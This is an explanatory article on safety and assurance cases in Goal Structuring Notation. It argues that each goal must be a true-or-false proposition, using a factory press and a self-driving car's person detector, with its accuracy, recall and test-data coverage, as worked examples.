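# Goals as true-or-false propositions in safety arguments, with accuracy thresholds and test completeness as examples

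## Safety cases and the goals they are built from

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system such as a railway or a self-driving car is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Safety standards and regulations require safety cases in several industries, including nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*). The broader term "assurance case" also covers arguments of this kind for other properties, such as security.

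In *Safety Case Notations*, a working paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, Holloway divides a safety case into explicit safety requirements, evidence that the system meets them, and an argument that links the evidence to the requirements. Outsiders tend to forget the argument, but without an explanation of what each test report or analysis is supposed to establish, a reader cannot tell whether the system meets its requirements. An argument without evidence gives the reader no reason to believe it. Holloway contrasts safety cases with an older style of regulation, in which a standard prescribes how the developer must work and the developer shows that it followed the procedure. In a safety case, the developer must show that the system itself meets its safety requirements.

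The developer or manufacturer normally writes the safety case, and a regulator, certification authority or independent assessor reviews it. The first international regulation for fully driverless systems, which the vehicle-regulation forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe adopted on 24 June 2026, divides the work this way. Its approach is based on a safety case that the manufacturer must supply, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The law firm Sidley described the reviewer's role under the draft rules that March in *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Authorities would judge whether the manufacturer's test environments and evidence, including simulations, were suitable, and could call for demonstrations, audits or further tests.

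A safety case has at least two parties, a builder and a reviewer. The reviewer usually did not build the system and has some reason to doubt the builder's claims. Much of the guidance on writing safety cases makes more sense with the reviewer in mind.

### Goal Structuring Notation

An author can write a safety case in ordinary prose. Holloway, who says he finds diagrams of arguments hard to follow, rewrote one in five text formats, ranging from plain paragraphs to something resembling a computer program. Many authors in industry still draw the argument, commonly in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN).

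GSN originated at the University of York in the early 1990s, in a project called ASAM-II, and its early development owed a good deal to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on arguments. Users from industry and universities worked out a common standard between 2007 and 2011 and issued the first version in November 2011. A second version followed in January 2018, and the current one, SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021), in May 2021. (SCSC is the Safety-Critical Systems Club, an English non-profit company for people who work on system safety.)

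A GSN diagram has six main kinds of element, each with its own shape. The examples below all come from the SCSC standard.

| Element | Shape | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim that forms part of the argument | "System X can tolerate single component failures" |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | A short account of how a goal follows from the goals beneath it | "Argument by appeal to elimination of all hazards" |
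| Solution | Circle | A reference to an item of evidence | "Fault Tree for Hazard H1" |
| Context | Box with rounded ends | A definition, a limit on scope, or a reference to a document that supplies one | "All identified system hazards" |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported | "All credible hazards have been identified" |
| Justification | Oval marked J | A reason for including a goal or choosing a strategy | "Domain Standard 123 permits SIL apportionment approach" |

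A fault tree is an analysis that traces a dangerous event back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. SIL stands for safety integrity level, a grade that sets how rigorously engineers must develop a safety function.

In GSN, a goal is a claim, which the author writes as though it were already true, such as "the press is safe". The word misleads most newcomers because in everyday English a goal is something to aim at, so they expect the rectangle to contain "make the press safe". "Claim" and "goal" are interchangeable below, and a "sub-goal" is a goal that supports another.

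Two kinds of link join the elements. SupportedBy, a line with a solid arrowhead, runs from a goal to the strategy, further goals or solution that support it. By drawing SupportedBy links from one goal to two others, the author asserts that if the lower two are true, the upper one is too. InContextOf, a line with a hollow arrowhead, runs from a goal or strategy to a context, an assumption or a justification. A context or assumption attached to a goal also applies to everything below that goal, so the author need not repeat it. A justification applies only to the element it is attached to.

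The diagram must not contain loops, because a goal in a loop would support itself, but one goal may support several others. By convention, the most general claim, called the top goal, sits at the top of the page, and the claims become more detailed further down until each branch ends in a solution. The strategies, drawn as parallelograms, only explain the reasoning, so the goals would still contain the argument if every strategy were deleted.

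According to the SCSC, using GSN does not establish that an argument is true, and the reader has to decide whether the author has supported the top goal well enough. The notation lays out the argument so that a reader can find the exact step that looks weak and ask about it.

### The factory press

The SCSC teaches the notation with the example of a fictional automated factory press. It builds the argument from the top down, using a six-step method from Tim Kelly's 1998 doctoral thesis at York. The person writing the argument states a goal, defines its terms, picks a strategy for supporting it and defines the strategy's terms. If the goal is simple enough, the writer then cites evidence for it directly. Otherwise, the writer adds the sub-goals that the strategy calls for and repeats the process for each one.

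The top goal is "Press is acceptably safe to operate within CCC Whatford Plant". Three contexts attached to it clarify what the claim covers by referring to the design of the press, how workers operate it, and the plant. No context defines "acceptably safe", because the argument below the goal is meant to give that phrase its meaning.

Two strategies support the top goal. One is to address every operating hazard the engineers have identified, and the other is to show compliance with every applicable safety standard and regulation. Each strategy needs its own context, a list of the hazards or of the standards, because "all identified operating hazards" means nothing definite until the reader can see the list. The lists determine the sub-goals. There are three standards or sets of regulations, so the author writes three compliance goals, one of which concerns the press's programmable electronics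 and the international standard IEC 61508. The three hazards are that the plunger could trap an operator's hands, that the drive machinery could trap an operator's hands, and that the drive machinery could trap an operator's upper body. For each hazard, the author claims that the press's design and safeguards sufficiently mitigate it.

The SCSC develops the case of hands in the drive machinery further. Two goals support the goal "Hazard of 'Operator Hands Trapped by Press Drive Machinery' is sufficiently mitigated": a safety cage surrounds the motor, clutch and drive belts, and the press will halt safely if anyone tampers with the cage. Under the cage goal is a claim that the design of the press provides adequate protection features, and the branch ends below that with a solution labelled "Inspection Report". The report contains the findings of an inspector who examined the press, so a reviewer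 who doubts the claim about the cage can read them.

The goal about tampering has no evidence yet. The SCSC marks it as needing more explanation, to show that neighbouring goals may take different amounts of work to finish. The two goals are meant to be enough together to establish that the hazard is under control. A reviewer who is satisfied about the cage still cannot accept the hazard goal, because a worker might be able to remove the cage while the belts are running. Without the hazard goal, the top goal lacks one of its supports.

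In practice, the layout helps a reviewer challenge specific parts of the argument. The reviewer can ask whether the list of hazards includes a part flying off, whether an intact cage and an automatic halt would be enough to protect an operator's hands, and whether the inspection report is relevant to the cage at all. The SCSC's guidance recommends citing the particular section of a document that supports a goal, rather than the whole document, where possible, though its own teaching example does not do this.

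Without the goals above it, the inspection report might still be excellent, but a reader would have to guess what it was for. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 2* (2018) calls this the "evidence without argument" problem and describes it in projects that give a certification authority a collection of safety reports with no coherent account of what they demonstrate. Its remedy is to work upwards from the reports, asking what claim each one could support and then how those claims combine.

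### A camera that must detect people

An inspector can examine a safety cage directly, but a machine learning component offers much less to inspect because developers do not write out its behaviour line by line. Paterson and colleagues explain that sets of example data largely replace the detailed specification a conventional programmer would work from. Much of the evidence in the safety case therefore consists of measurements on data, and the goals concern those measurements and the data behind them.

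The example from here on is a self-driving car with a camera component that must detect people in the road ahead. For each image, the component answers either "person" or "no person". Real detectors do more. Paterson and colleagues discuss one that looks for road signs. It draws a box around each object in the image and then labels what is in the box, so it can also put a real sign in the wrong place. The yes-or-no version is enough for most of what follows.

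The developers of such a component begin with *training data*, a collection of images that people have labelled with the right answer. The training data are pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where each x is an image and each y is its label. An unknown rule f gives the correct label for each image, so y = f(x). Training adjusts the settings of a mathematical function h until its answers on the training data come close to the labels. The resulting h is the *trained model*. A single high-definition colour image contains over six million numbers, so nobody can check h on every possible input. Nobody can write down f to compare it with h, either.

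A model may do very well on images it was trained on and badly on new ones. Developers therefore keep some labelled images, the *test data*, out of training. Paterson and colleagues separate "internal test data" from "verification data", which they use later to check whether the model meets its safety requirements. Here, "test data" covers both kinds, since the model learned from neither.

Suppose the test data for the person detector consist of 1,000 images, of which 200 show a person and 800 do not, and suppose the model gives these answers (the figures are invented):

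| | Model answers "person" | Model answers "no person" |
|---|---|---|
| Image shows a person | 184 | 16 |
| Image shows no person | 24 | 776 |

*Accuracy* is the share of all answers that are correct. Here the model is right on 184 + 776 = 960 images out of 1,000, an accuracy of 96%. A *false negative* is a case where a person is there and the model answers "no person", and the table has 16 of them. *Recall* is the share of the images showing a person in which the model finds one:

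recall = 184 / (184 + 16) = 92%.

The two percentages come from the same test and differ because recall ignores the 800 empty images, most of which were easy for the model.

The 24 false alarms in the lower row are false positives, which also affect safety, though less obviously. Paterson and colleagues point out that a car that misses a stop sign can enter a junction at speed, while one that detects a stop sign that isn't there can brake for no reason with another vehicle close behind. Both dangers also apply to detecting people in the road, but missing a person is clearly the worse error.

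The last term is the *operating domain*, the range of conditions in which the system is meant to work. Engineers of self-driving vehicles usually call it the "operational design domain". For their sign detector, Paterson and colleagues list rain, fog, the angle of glare, ambient light, and how far something hides or damages the sign, each with a range of values. For the person detector, suppose the operating domain is city streets by day and night, in dry weather or rain, but not in snow. The 92% figure was measured on the 1,000 test images. If the developers took all of those images on bright summer afternoons, nobody can infer from the figure how often the model would miss a pedestrian in a dark coat on a wet November night, even though the operating domain includes those conditions.

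In a safety case for this car, the manufacturer would state goals about the model's accuracy or recall and about the make-up of its test data, where the press argument refers to its safety cage. The manufacturer would cite test results instead of the inspection report. In both arguments, each goal must be a statement that is either true or false.

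## What makes a goal a proposition

A proposition is what a statement asserts, and it is either true or false. "A safety cage surrounds the motor" states a proposition. "Fit a safety cage", "safety cage" and "Is there a safety cage?" do not, though an engineer could easily write any of them in a GSN rectangle.

### How the guidance words the rule

In clause 1.4.2 of its 2018 standard, SCSC requires each goal to contain a single statement, expressed as a proposition in a sentence made of a noun phrase and a verb phrase. In the sample goal "System X can tolerate single component failures", the noun phrase "System X" identifies what the claim is about, and the rest is the verb phrase, which asserts something about System X.

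The 2021 version has the same rule in almost the same words, as clause 1:2.3.2. In its glossary, SCSC defines a claim as "a proposition being asserted by the author that is a true or false statement", as it did in the 2018 glossary. Both versions place the rule in the part that defines the notation, so a question written as a goal breaks the notation. Most of the advice on avoiding vague or overloaded goals comes later, in a part that is only guidance.

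The rule has a condition on meaning and a condition on grammar, and a sentence can meet the second without meeting the first. "The model should detect cyclists" has a noun phrase and a verb phrase, but a reader can't tell from it whether the model detects cyclists. Checking the grammar is still a useful first step, because a reviewer can do it without knowing anything about the system.

The UK Ministry of Defence gives nearly the same instruction in ASEMS Online's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*. It says that goals, assumptions and justifications should each be a single unambiguous statement that is either true or false, such as the goal "Component A has no critical failure modes". It also wants goals to be "positive statements of objectives to be achieved, not requirements or aspirations". The phrase "objectives to be achieved" is unfortunate, since an objective still to be achieved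 is hard to tell from an aspiration. The sample goal is a better guide because it describes Component A's current state.

The Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM) is a common format for tools that store assurance cases, published by the Object Management Group (OMG), an industry body for software standards. In SACM 2.1, a proposition can be true or false but not both. OMG also treats the links in an argument as propositions, so a reviewer can dispute a link such as "these two sub-goals are enough to establish this goal". Ruling out "both" is useful, but badly written goals, such as "the model is adequate", are more often neither true nor false. SCSC's definition of a claim excludes such goals more plainly.

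The most practical version of the rule is in the *Model* of Trustable, a software project hosted by the Eclipse Foundation. It requires a statement to have a meaningful interpretation whether the reader supposes it true or false. Its example of a good statement is that Trustable provides tools implemented in Python. If that is false, Trustable may or may not offer tools, but none of them are in Python. Its example of a bad statement is "Trustable should be written in Python", because it is unclear who thinks so and whether this includes the documentation. Trustable recommends affirmative single sentences in the indicative mood, the third person and the present tense, but allows for sensible exceptions.

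In this test, supposing the statement false reveals more than supposing it true, because authors naturally have the true case in mind as they write. For example, "The model detects people in the rain" could be false because the model missed one person, half of them, or everyone. The author has not decided how many misses would make the statement false, so the goal is not ready.

The Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance platform (TEA) offers tools and guidance for assurance cases. Its *Element Types Guide* adds that a statement is not a useful "property claim" if nobody can validate it against evidence or if it could not conceivably be wrong. "The model detects people as well as its training allows" has the second problem, because whatever the test results, someone defending it can reply that the training allowed no better. One of TEA's good examples is that a model achieves over 95% accuracy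 on a validation dataset, which could turn out to be false.

TEA imposes these conditions on property claims, the specific claims lower in the argument. It has a separate category of "goal claims" for the top, and describes them as normative, meaning that they state what should be true. One of its samples is "The AI model produces fair outcomes for all demographic groups". This is phrased as a fact, but it has no settled truth value until the author defines a fair outcome and lists the groups. Fairness might mean that the model makes mistakes equally often for each group, or that each group receives favourable decisions at the same rate, and a model can meet one definition but not the other. TEA's sample evidence includes an audit that found "demographic parity within 2%", which is roughly the second definition, so an author could use that one. Its sample property claim that the training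 data include "representative samples from all demographic groups" also needs a definition of "representative".

### Being true, being decidable and being satisfied

People who call a goal "true or false" may mean that it has a truth value, that evidence could settle it, or that a reviewer has accepted it. Guidance often doesn't distinguish these meanings. Adelard sells a tool for drawing GSN diagrams, and its *Goal structuring notation* describes a goal as a claim that "can be assessed to be true or false". Being assessable is a stronger condition than being true or false, and SCSC's definition of a claim does not include it.

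A proposition has a truth value even if nobody knows what it is. A logic course at UT Austin gives the example "There was life on Earth 4 billion years ago", which was true or false long before anyone could investigate it. In *SBVR 1.1 RTF*, OMG's record of revisions to its vocabulary standard for business rules, the editors agreed to add a note that a proposition is true or false whether or not anyone knows which or cares.

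A goal is *decidable* if its author can say in advance what evidence would show that it is satisfied and what evidence would show that it is not. (Computer scientists use the word differently.) A goal can be true or false without being decidable. Suppose the developers of the person detector drove the car around a city last winter, and the car saved an image only when the model answered "person". The goal "During last winter's road trials, the model missed fewer than ten people" is either true or false, because the model missed some definite number of people. But the car did not save the images that would show the misses, and if nobody in the car was keeping count, no evidence can show whether the goal is true.

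If the developers had set the car to save every image, the same goal would have been decidable. Whether a goal is decidable can depend on what the developers record, which is a good reason to write the goals before running the trials.

Testing can show that some goals are false but not that they are true. One example is "The model gives the correct answer for every image the camera could produce." A single test in which the model misses a pedestrian would disprove this goal, but there are far too many possible images to prove it by testing. The goal still meets TEA's condition that a claim could be wrong.

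Settling a goal does not require proof. SCSC warns that safety arguments are generally inductive, so nobody can establish their conclusions with certainty. ASEMS Online lists the kinds of argument that can link evidence to a goal, in rough order of merit: formal proof and repeatable measurement, then statistical analysis, then independent review, then indirect support such as staff competence. A goal about a model's recall would normally rest on statistics, but it can still be decidable, provided the author says which results would count for it and which against.

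Being able to decide whether a goal is true or false matters most at the bottom of the argument, where evidence supports a goal directly. No single test could settle a higher-level goal such as "Press is acceptably safe to operate within CCC Whatford Plant", so the reviewer judges it through the goals beneath it about cages, guards and compliance.

A goal is *satisfied* when a reviewer judges it true on the evidence offered, and the reviewer can be mistaken. Take the goal "Version 3 of the model finds a person in at least 180 of the 200 test images that show one". The manufacturer submits a report with a score of 184, and the reviewer accepts it. A month later, an engineer discovers that the test script had loaded version 2. She reruns the test with version 3, which scores 171. The goal was already false when the reviewer accepted it. This kind of mix-up is common enough that SCSC uses test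 evidence from an earlier software version as an example of a problem of relevance.

A goal can also be true before anyone has evidence for it. The press may well halt as intended if anyone tampers with its cage, but no careful reviewer would call that goal satisfied yet, because it still lacks evidence.

Designers of software for safety cases have had to distinguish false claims from claims that are unsupported or in doubt. In SACM, an author can mark a claim as asserted, assumed, in need of support, axiomatic or defeated by counter-evidence. OMG adds that if a claim is not marked "assumed", the author must support it but has not declared it false. *OntoGSN* (Bueno Momčilović, Gallina and colleagues, 2025) turns the GSN standard into a formal vocabulary that computers can process. Each element has separate entries for whether it is true, valid, in doubt or defeated, so a tool can record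 a goal as in doubt without recording it as false.

In forensic science, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's lexicon entry *proposition* gives the definition "statement that is either true or false, the truth of which is uncertain", which it takes from a 2025 international standard. This describes a goal under review fairly well, though SCSC does not require a claim to be uncertain.

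### Requirements, tasks, topics, questions and reports

A project produces a lot of text that looks as if it belongs in a goal. The table shows five typical items for the person detector, each rewritten as a goal.

| Kind of text | As first written | Rewritten as a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | "The model shall find a person in at least 90% of the test images that show one" | "The model finds a person in at least 90% of the test images that show one" |
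| Task | "Test the model on night images" | "The developers have tested the model on every night image in the test data" |
| Topic | "Model accuracy" | "The model's accuracy on the test data is at least 95%" |
| Question | "Do the test data include rain?" | "The test data include at least 20 images of people in the rain" |
| Evidence reference | "Night test report, section 4" | "Section 4 of the night test report gives the model's answer for every night image in the test data" |

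Changing one word turns the requirement into a goal, which is true or false. The requirement itself is an instruction, which the model can meet or fail to meet. If the model finds only 80% of the people, the goal is false, but the requirement still applies. An author can also convert a requirement by adding that the system meets it, as SCSC does in the sample goal "Requirement 6.3 (Defence in Depth) has been met". This works for any requirement, but the reader has to look in another document to find out what the claim is.

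Trustable instead classifies statements by their position. A statement is a "Request" if other statements lie below it and a "Claim" if others lie above it, so a statement in the middle is both. The people working below it have to establish what it states, and the people above it may rely on the same indicative sentence.

The obvious way to rewrite a task as a proposition may not produce the goal the argument needs. "The developers have tested the model on every night image" can be true even if the model missed every pedestrian. Adelard's sample goal "Unit testing is complete" has the same limitation, because it is a claim about the work and the software may have failed half the tests. If the argument depends on how well the model performs at night, the goal should be a claim about that performance, with the test as evidence.

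A topic such as "Model accuracy" is only a noun phrase, so the author still has to supply the whole claim. The same phrase could head an excellent result or a terrible one. A question is closer to a goal because its possible answers are claims, but the author still has to pick one and assert it. Simply answering "yes" to the question about rain would be true if a single image showed drizzle, so the rewritten goal includes a number.

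An evidence reference belongs in a solution. SCSC states that solutions make no claim and requires them to be noun phrases, so "Night test report, section 4" is correct as a solution. Naming a report doesn't assert any of the statements in it, so SCSC considers it best practice for the goal directly above a solution to assert unambiguously the property of the evidence that the argument relies on.

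Claims also appear in strategies. Suppose an author writes "Argument over lighting, the only condition that affects recall" instead of "Argument over each lighting condition". The words after the comma are a strong claim, since rain and fog might matter just as much. SCSC warns that the goals below a strategy cannot properly support a claim inside it, so the claim goes unexamined. The author should move the claim into a goal and defend it, or declare it as an assumption, which is also a proposition in GSN.

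### One claim in each goal

SCSC illustrates the single-claim rule with the statement "the design accommodates common-cause and common-mode faults", which it splits into two goals, one for each kind of fault. Engineers' definitions vary slightly, but a common-cause fault is roughly one event that disables several components, such as a flood that shorts out both a computer and its backup. In a common-mode fault, several components fail in the same way, as when both computers run the same program and hit the same bug.

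The original sentence is still a proposition, because it is true if the design copes with both kinds of fault and false otherwise. The objection to it is practical. A drawing of a waterproof wall between the computers would have to serve as evidence for the whole goal, even though the wall protects against the flood and does nothing about the bug. A reviewer who only rejects the goal doesn't tell the author which half to fix. The difficulty grows quickly with the number of claims. "The model detects pedestrians and cyclists by day and by night" contains four claims, each of which could be true or false, giving 2⁴ = 16 combinations. The goal is true in only one of them, and the 15 that make it false range from a weakness with cyclists at night to a model that detects nobody.

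Joining claims can also leave the meaning unclear. Suppose that 150 of the 200 test images showing a person come from daytime and 50 from night, and that the model finds the person in 146 of the daytime images and 38 of the night ones:

overall recall = (146 + 38) / 200 = 92%; daytime recall = 146 / 150 ≈ 97%; night recall = 38 / 50 = 76%.

The goal "the model finds at least 90% of people by day and night" is ambiguous because it is true of all the images together but false of the night images alone. *SBVR11 128*, a list of proposed clarifications to OMG's business vocabulary, says that an ambiguous sentence representing two propositions should count as two separate statements. An author who splits the goal into one for day and one for night has to choose the stricter reading, and the night goal is then false.

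SCSC suggests that a goal may contain several claims if it has more than one verb phrase, or more than one noun phrase before a single verb phrase. These signs are only hints. For example, the press argument's goal "Motor / Clutch / Drive Belts surrounded with safety cage" has three noun phrases before one verb phrase, but an inspector can check the single cage in one look, so splitting the goal in three would gain very little.

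The word "or" needs different handling from "and". Suppose the car also has a radar, and the author writes "For every person within 30 metres, the camera or the radar detects that person". Splitting this would give one goal that the camera detects every person and another that the radar does. Both could be false while the original is true, because each sensor might catch the people the other misses. The original makes a single claim about the two sensors together, so the author should leave it whole.

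## Why the argument needs goals that are true or false

The case for the rule depends on how the goals in a safety case support one another. It has four premises:

1. In drawing each step, the author asserts that if the sub-goals are true, the parent goal is true.
2. That "if … then" statement has a definite meaning only if one can say what would make each of its parts true.
3. A reviewer can reject a goal as false only if something would count as its being false.
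4. When a sub-goal turns out to be false, people need to see which parent goals have lost their support.

The first premise comes almost word for word from clause 1.3.2 of the 2018 GSN standard, where SCSC explains that two true sub-goals are "sufficient to establish" their parent goal. Clause 1.3.5 treats evidence the same way, so an author who links a solution to a goal asserts that the evidence is enough to establish that the goal is true. The other three premises concern what such an assertion requires of the goals.

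### Two reviewers and one step

Suppose the manufacturer of the self-driving car writes the goal "The person detector is ready for use in its operating domain" and supports it with two sub-goals, "The model meets its accuracy requirement" and "Testing was adequate". The requirement is at least 95% accuracy on the test data, and the model scored 96%. Suppose also that 12 of the 1,000 test images show a person in the rain.

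Two reviewers, Anna and Ben, agree that a detector is ready if it meets its accuracy requirement and its testing was adequate, and both accept the reported figures. Anna thinks testing is adequate when there are enough images to measure overall accuracy. She considers a thousand enough, so she accepts the parent goal. Ben thinks testing is adequate only when it includes enough images of every condition in the operating domain. He considers twelve images of people in the rain too few, so he rejects the parent goal. Recounting the images would not resolve their disagreement, because they already agree on the facts about the car and the test.

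They also agree about the step less than they think, because each has accepted a different conditional with the same wording. Anna takes it to mean that the detector is ready if it meets its accuracy requirement and the developers used enough images overall. Ben would reject that, since both conditions could be met without a single image of rain in the test.

If the author replaces "Testing was adequate" with "The test data include at least 20 images of people in the rain", both reviewers will call the new sub-goal false. If the author writes "The test data contain at least 1,000 images", both will call it true, and Ben will object to the step instead. Either way, the reviewers can see what they disagree about, and the manufacturer can tell whether to collect more images or defend the reasoning.

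In *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, Rushby (2015) suggests a way to test a step in the argument. The reviewer imagines a situation in which the parent goal is false and checks that at least one sub-goal rules that situation out. This test depends on the goals having definite meanings. Rushby's example comes from DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft. The parent goal is that the software requirements correctly represent the requirements for the whole system, and he imagines a software requirement for some behaviour that is not in the system requirements.

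The sub-claim that the software requirements "comply" with the system requirements does not exclude this extra behaviour, because it covers only behaviour that the system requirements mention. A second sub-claim, that the software requirements are "traceable" to the system requirements, may exclude it, depending on what "traceable" means. If it means only that each explicit condition traces back to a system requirement, the extra behaviour could still be introduced by a default clause, which states what the software does when none of the listed conditions applies. Rushby proposes defining "traceable" more precisely and then re-examining the support for that sub-claim.

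A vague conditional can still settle some cases. If the developers had used only three test images, Anna and Ben would both have called the testing inadequate. But few manufacturers would submit a safety case based on three images, so reviewers spend most of their time on cases where it is unclear whether a vague word applies.

### When true sub-goals only make the parent likely

The first premise sets a high standard. In a *deductive* argument, true premises guarantee a true conclusion. In an *inductive* argument, they support the conclusion without guaranteeing it. In an inductive example that Rushby takes from Toulmin, scarcely any Swedes are Roman Catholics and Peterson is a Swede, so Peterson is almost certainly not a Roman Catholic. A safety case as a whole is inductive, because nobody can think of everything that might go wrong with a system. A critic might therefore conclude that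 the first premise is false of real safety cases.

Rushby accepts that the whole case is inductive, but he wants to confine the doubt to the steps that connect evidence to goals. At those steps, a reviewer weighs the evidence and, once it is strong enough, treats the goal it supports as a fact. Every step from goals to a higher goal should then be deductive.

One of his arguments concerns missing sub-goals. In the factory press example, one sub-goal states that a cage surrounds the drive machinery, and the other that the press halts safely if anyone tampers with the cage. If "halts safely" means only that the press shuts down without damage, the belts might keep moving for two seconds afterwards, long enough to trap a hand. A third sub-goal, "The belts stop before anyone can reach them", would close that gap. In Rushby's notation, the author replaces

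p₁ AND p₂ SUGGESTS c

with

a AND p₁ AND p₂ IMPLIES c,

where a is the missing sub-goal (the author may also have to adjust p₁ and p₂ to fit with it). If the author knows anything about a, leaving it out is irresponsible. If the author knows nothing about it, Rushby argues, nobody can estimate how much doubt the inductive step leaves.

This doesn't quite follow, since people often know how frequently something goes wrong without knowing what will go wrong next. If one in ten earlier arguments about presses had overlooked something important, that rate would be some guide to the next one. Rushby's main reason for preferring deductive steps is more convincing. Reviewers can check a deductive step by asking a definite question, whether the sub-goals could all be true and the parent false. They have no agreed test of when an inductive step has enough sub-goals, and authors are tempted to add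 more claims just in case.

Rushby considers the objection that deductive steps may be very hard to write. He thinks this may simply reflect how hard it is to show that a system is safe. Another objection is that the evidence may be weaker for sub-goals strong enough to guarantee the parent goal than for more modest ones. He replies that if neither kind of sub-goal gives a satisfactory argument, the engineers should change the system's design.

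A more philosophical objection is that nobody can list all the exceptions even to a scientific law. A metal bar lengthens in proportion to its rise in temperature, but not if something rigid encases part of it or someone is hammering one end flat. A step in a safety case could have unlisted exceptions too. Rushby answers that labelling the step inductive for this reason gives the reviewer no useful information, whereas an author who calls it deductive is committed to having found every exception that matters. He admits that this is philosophical hubris, but expects it to produce better reviews. He calls his proposal radical and leaves open whether it is feasible in practice.

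Anyone who finds it infeasible can weaken the first premise to "if the sub-goals are true, the parent is probably true". This still requires goals that are true or false, because a probability is the probability that something is true. Saying "Testing was probably adequate" would not help Anna and Ben, because both are sure how many images show rain.

The parent goal also needs a meaning beyond the goals beneath it, so that it could be false even when they are all true. In the press argument, the goals beneath "acceptably safe" are meant to give the phrase its meaning. If it meant only those goals, the step from them to the top goal would be deductive by definition, and it would make no sense to ask whether the list of hazards had left out a flying part. That question does make sense, so the top goal must claim something more than the goals beneath it.

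### Rejecting a goal and tracing what depended on it

A reviewer can reject a goal without calling it false. Ben could send "Testing was adequate" back because he cannot tell what it means, or because no evidence supports it. But the author could answer a complaint about wording by rewording the goal, without changing the car or the tests. To object that the detector itself is not good enough, Ben needs a goal that the test results could contradict. The third premise therefore holds only for rejecting a goal as false, which is why it includes those words.

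Rushby worries in particular about confirmation bias, the tendency to look for information that supports what one already believes. The developers of a system want its safety case to succeed. His main safeguard is to have several reviewers with different points of view look for ways the argument could fail. They can do this for a goal only if some possible finding would count against it.

The fourth premise needs care because a false sub-goal does not make its parent false. If an inspector finds a gap in the cage around the press, workers' hands may still be safe because the gap is too small to reach through. But the argument no longer supports the parent goal that workers' hands are safe.

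One sub-goal can support several parent goals. Suppose "Every test image has the correct label" supports separate goals about the detector's accuracy, its recall by day and its recall at night. If an engineer finds a batch of wrong labels, the sub-goal is false and all three goals lose that support, while a goal about the car's brakes is unaffected. If the sub-goal were "The labels are of good quality", the team would first have to agree on whether the wrong labels made it false.

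Bueno Momčilović and colleagues include this kind of tracing in OntoGSN, their formal vocabulary for GSN. Under its rules, a "false" status can pass from one element to related elements, but a "true" status does not pass automatically. If an assumption is not true, the software also marks any goal that depends on it as not true, which does not logically follow. A press could be safe even if its engineers missed a credible hazard, because the cage might happen to protect workers from it. "Unsupported" would be a more accurate label for the goal.

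### The value of discussion

Some people value a safety case mainly for the discussion it prompts. SCSC gives this view some support, describing GSN's key benefit as better understanding among developers, assessors and certification authorities, which can improve their debates and help them agree sooner. To people who hold this view, "Testing was adequate" is already useful if it leads Ben to ask "Adequate for what?", and insisting on a true-or-false goal may look pedantic.

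This is reasonable for early drafts, where a vague goal can hold a place in the diagram while engineers work out what they want to claim. But SCSC's own example of a useful debate starts from more definite goals. Its sample diagram includes the claims that developers built a primary protection system to safety integrity level 4 and a secondary one to level 2. A reader could question whether anyone has shown that these levels suit the hazards, and the author might then have to justify them. The reader can raise this question because the goals name the levels. A goal such as "Both systems meet suitable levels" would have given the reader much less to question.

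The discussion also has to end in a decision about whether to use the system, and people who took no part in it will later rely on the written case. Rushby contrasts safety with subjects such as ethics and aesthetics, where reasonable people may disagree. Logicians have methods for drawing a provisional conclusion from conflicting opinions, but he wants reviewers of a safety case to resolve the conflict and agree on the facts instead. Authors who value discussion can therefore leave a goal vague for a while, but they should replace it before anyone relies on it.

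### What a program can check

Once goals are true or false, software can check some of the reasoning. People are not especially good at this. Rushby cites Greenwell and colleagues, who found fallacies in all three published assurance cases they examined. Different reviewers found different errors, so one more careful reader may not be enough.

A theorem prover is a program that checks whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Rushby illustrates its limits with variations on a standard example. A theorem prover would report an error if someone concluded from "All men are mortal" and "Socrates is a man" that Socrates is dead, because that does not follow. It would accept the conclusion that Spiderman is mortal if the premises were "All men are mortal" and "Spiderman is a man". The fault there is in the premise about Spiderman, which the program cannot check. The reviewer who accepted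 version 3 of the person detector on the basis of a test of version 2 had the same kind of problem, since the reasoning above that goal could have been perfect.

A program can check an argument only if the goals are written in a form it can process. In *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines*, Murphy, Viger and colleagues (2025) allow a goal to be either a proposition in formal logic or a pair ⟨M, P⟩. M is the subject, such as a model of a system, and P is a predicate, a function that returns "true" or "false" for each possible subject. The goal asserts that P(M) is true. For the person detector, P could be "finds a person in at least 180 of the 200 test images that show one". Version 2 found 184 and version 3 found 171, so P(version 2) is true and P(version 3) is false. Writing the subject separately makes it harder to overlook which version the goal is about.

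A step is sound, in their definition, if the sub-goals together logically imply the parent:

(g₁ AND g₂ AND … AND gₙ) IMPLIES g.

This is the strict deductive form of the first premise, written in symbols. Murphy and colleagues also define reusable templates for argument steps and prove them sound under stated conditions. One template handles a goal of the form "P(x) is true for every x in the set S". The person writing the argument divides S into smaller sets X₁, …, Xₙ and writes a sub-goal for each. The step is sound if the smaller sets together contain everything in S.

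Suppose S is the 24 hours of the day, and P(x) is "the model finds at least 90% of the people in the test images from hour x". An author might write one sub-goal for day, covering the hours that begin at 07:00 through 18:00, and one for night, covering 20:00 through 05:00. A program can immediately detect that the hours beginning at 06:00 and 19:00 are missing, but a human reviewer who reads "day" and "night" could easily overlook the gap. In many places, the missing hours include dawn or dusk for part of the year.

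Murphy and colleagues developed this approach for product lines, families of products that share some features but not others. A car with ten optional features can come in up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, versions, and a goal may be true of the versions with a radar and false of those without one. Writing a separate safety case for every version would be impractical, so the researchers build a single case that records which versions each part applies to. Its results must match those the developers would get by analysing each version separately. The researchers also identify which parts of the case need revision when the product line changes, and demonstrate the method on a line of medical devices.

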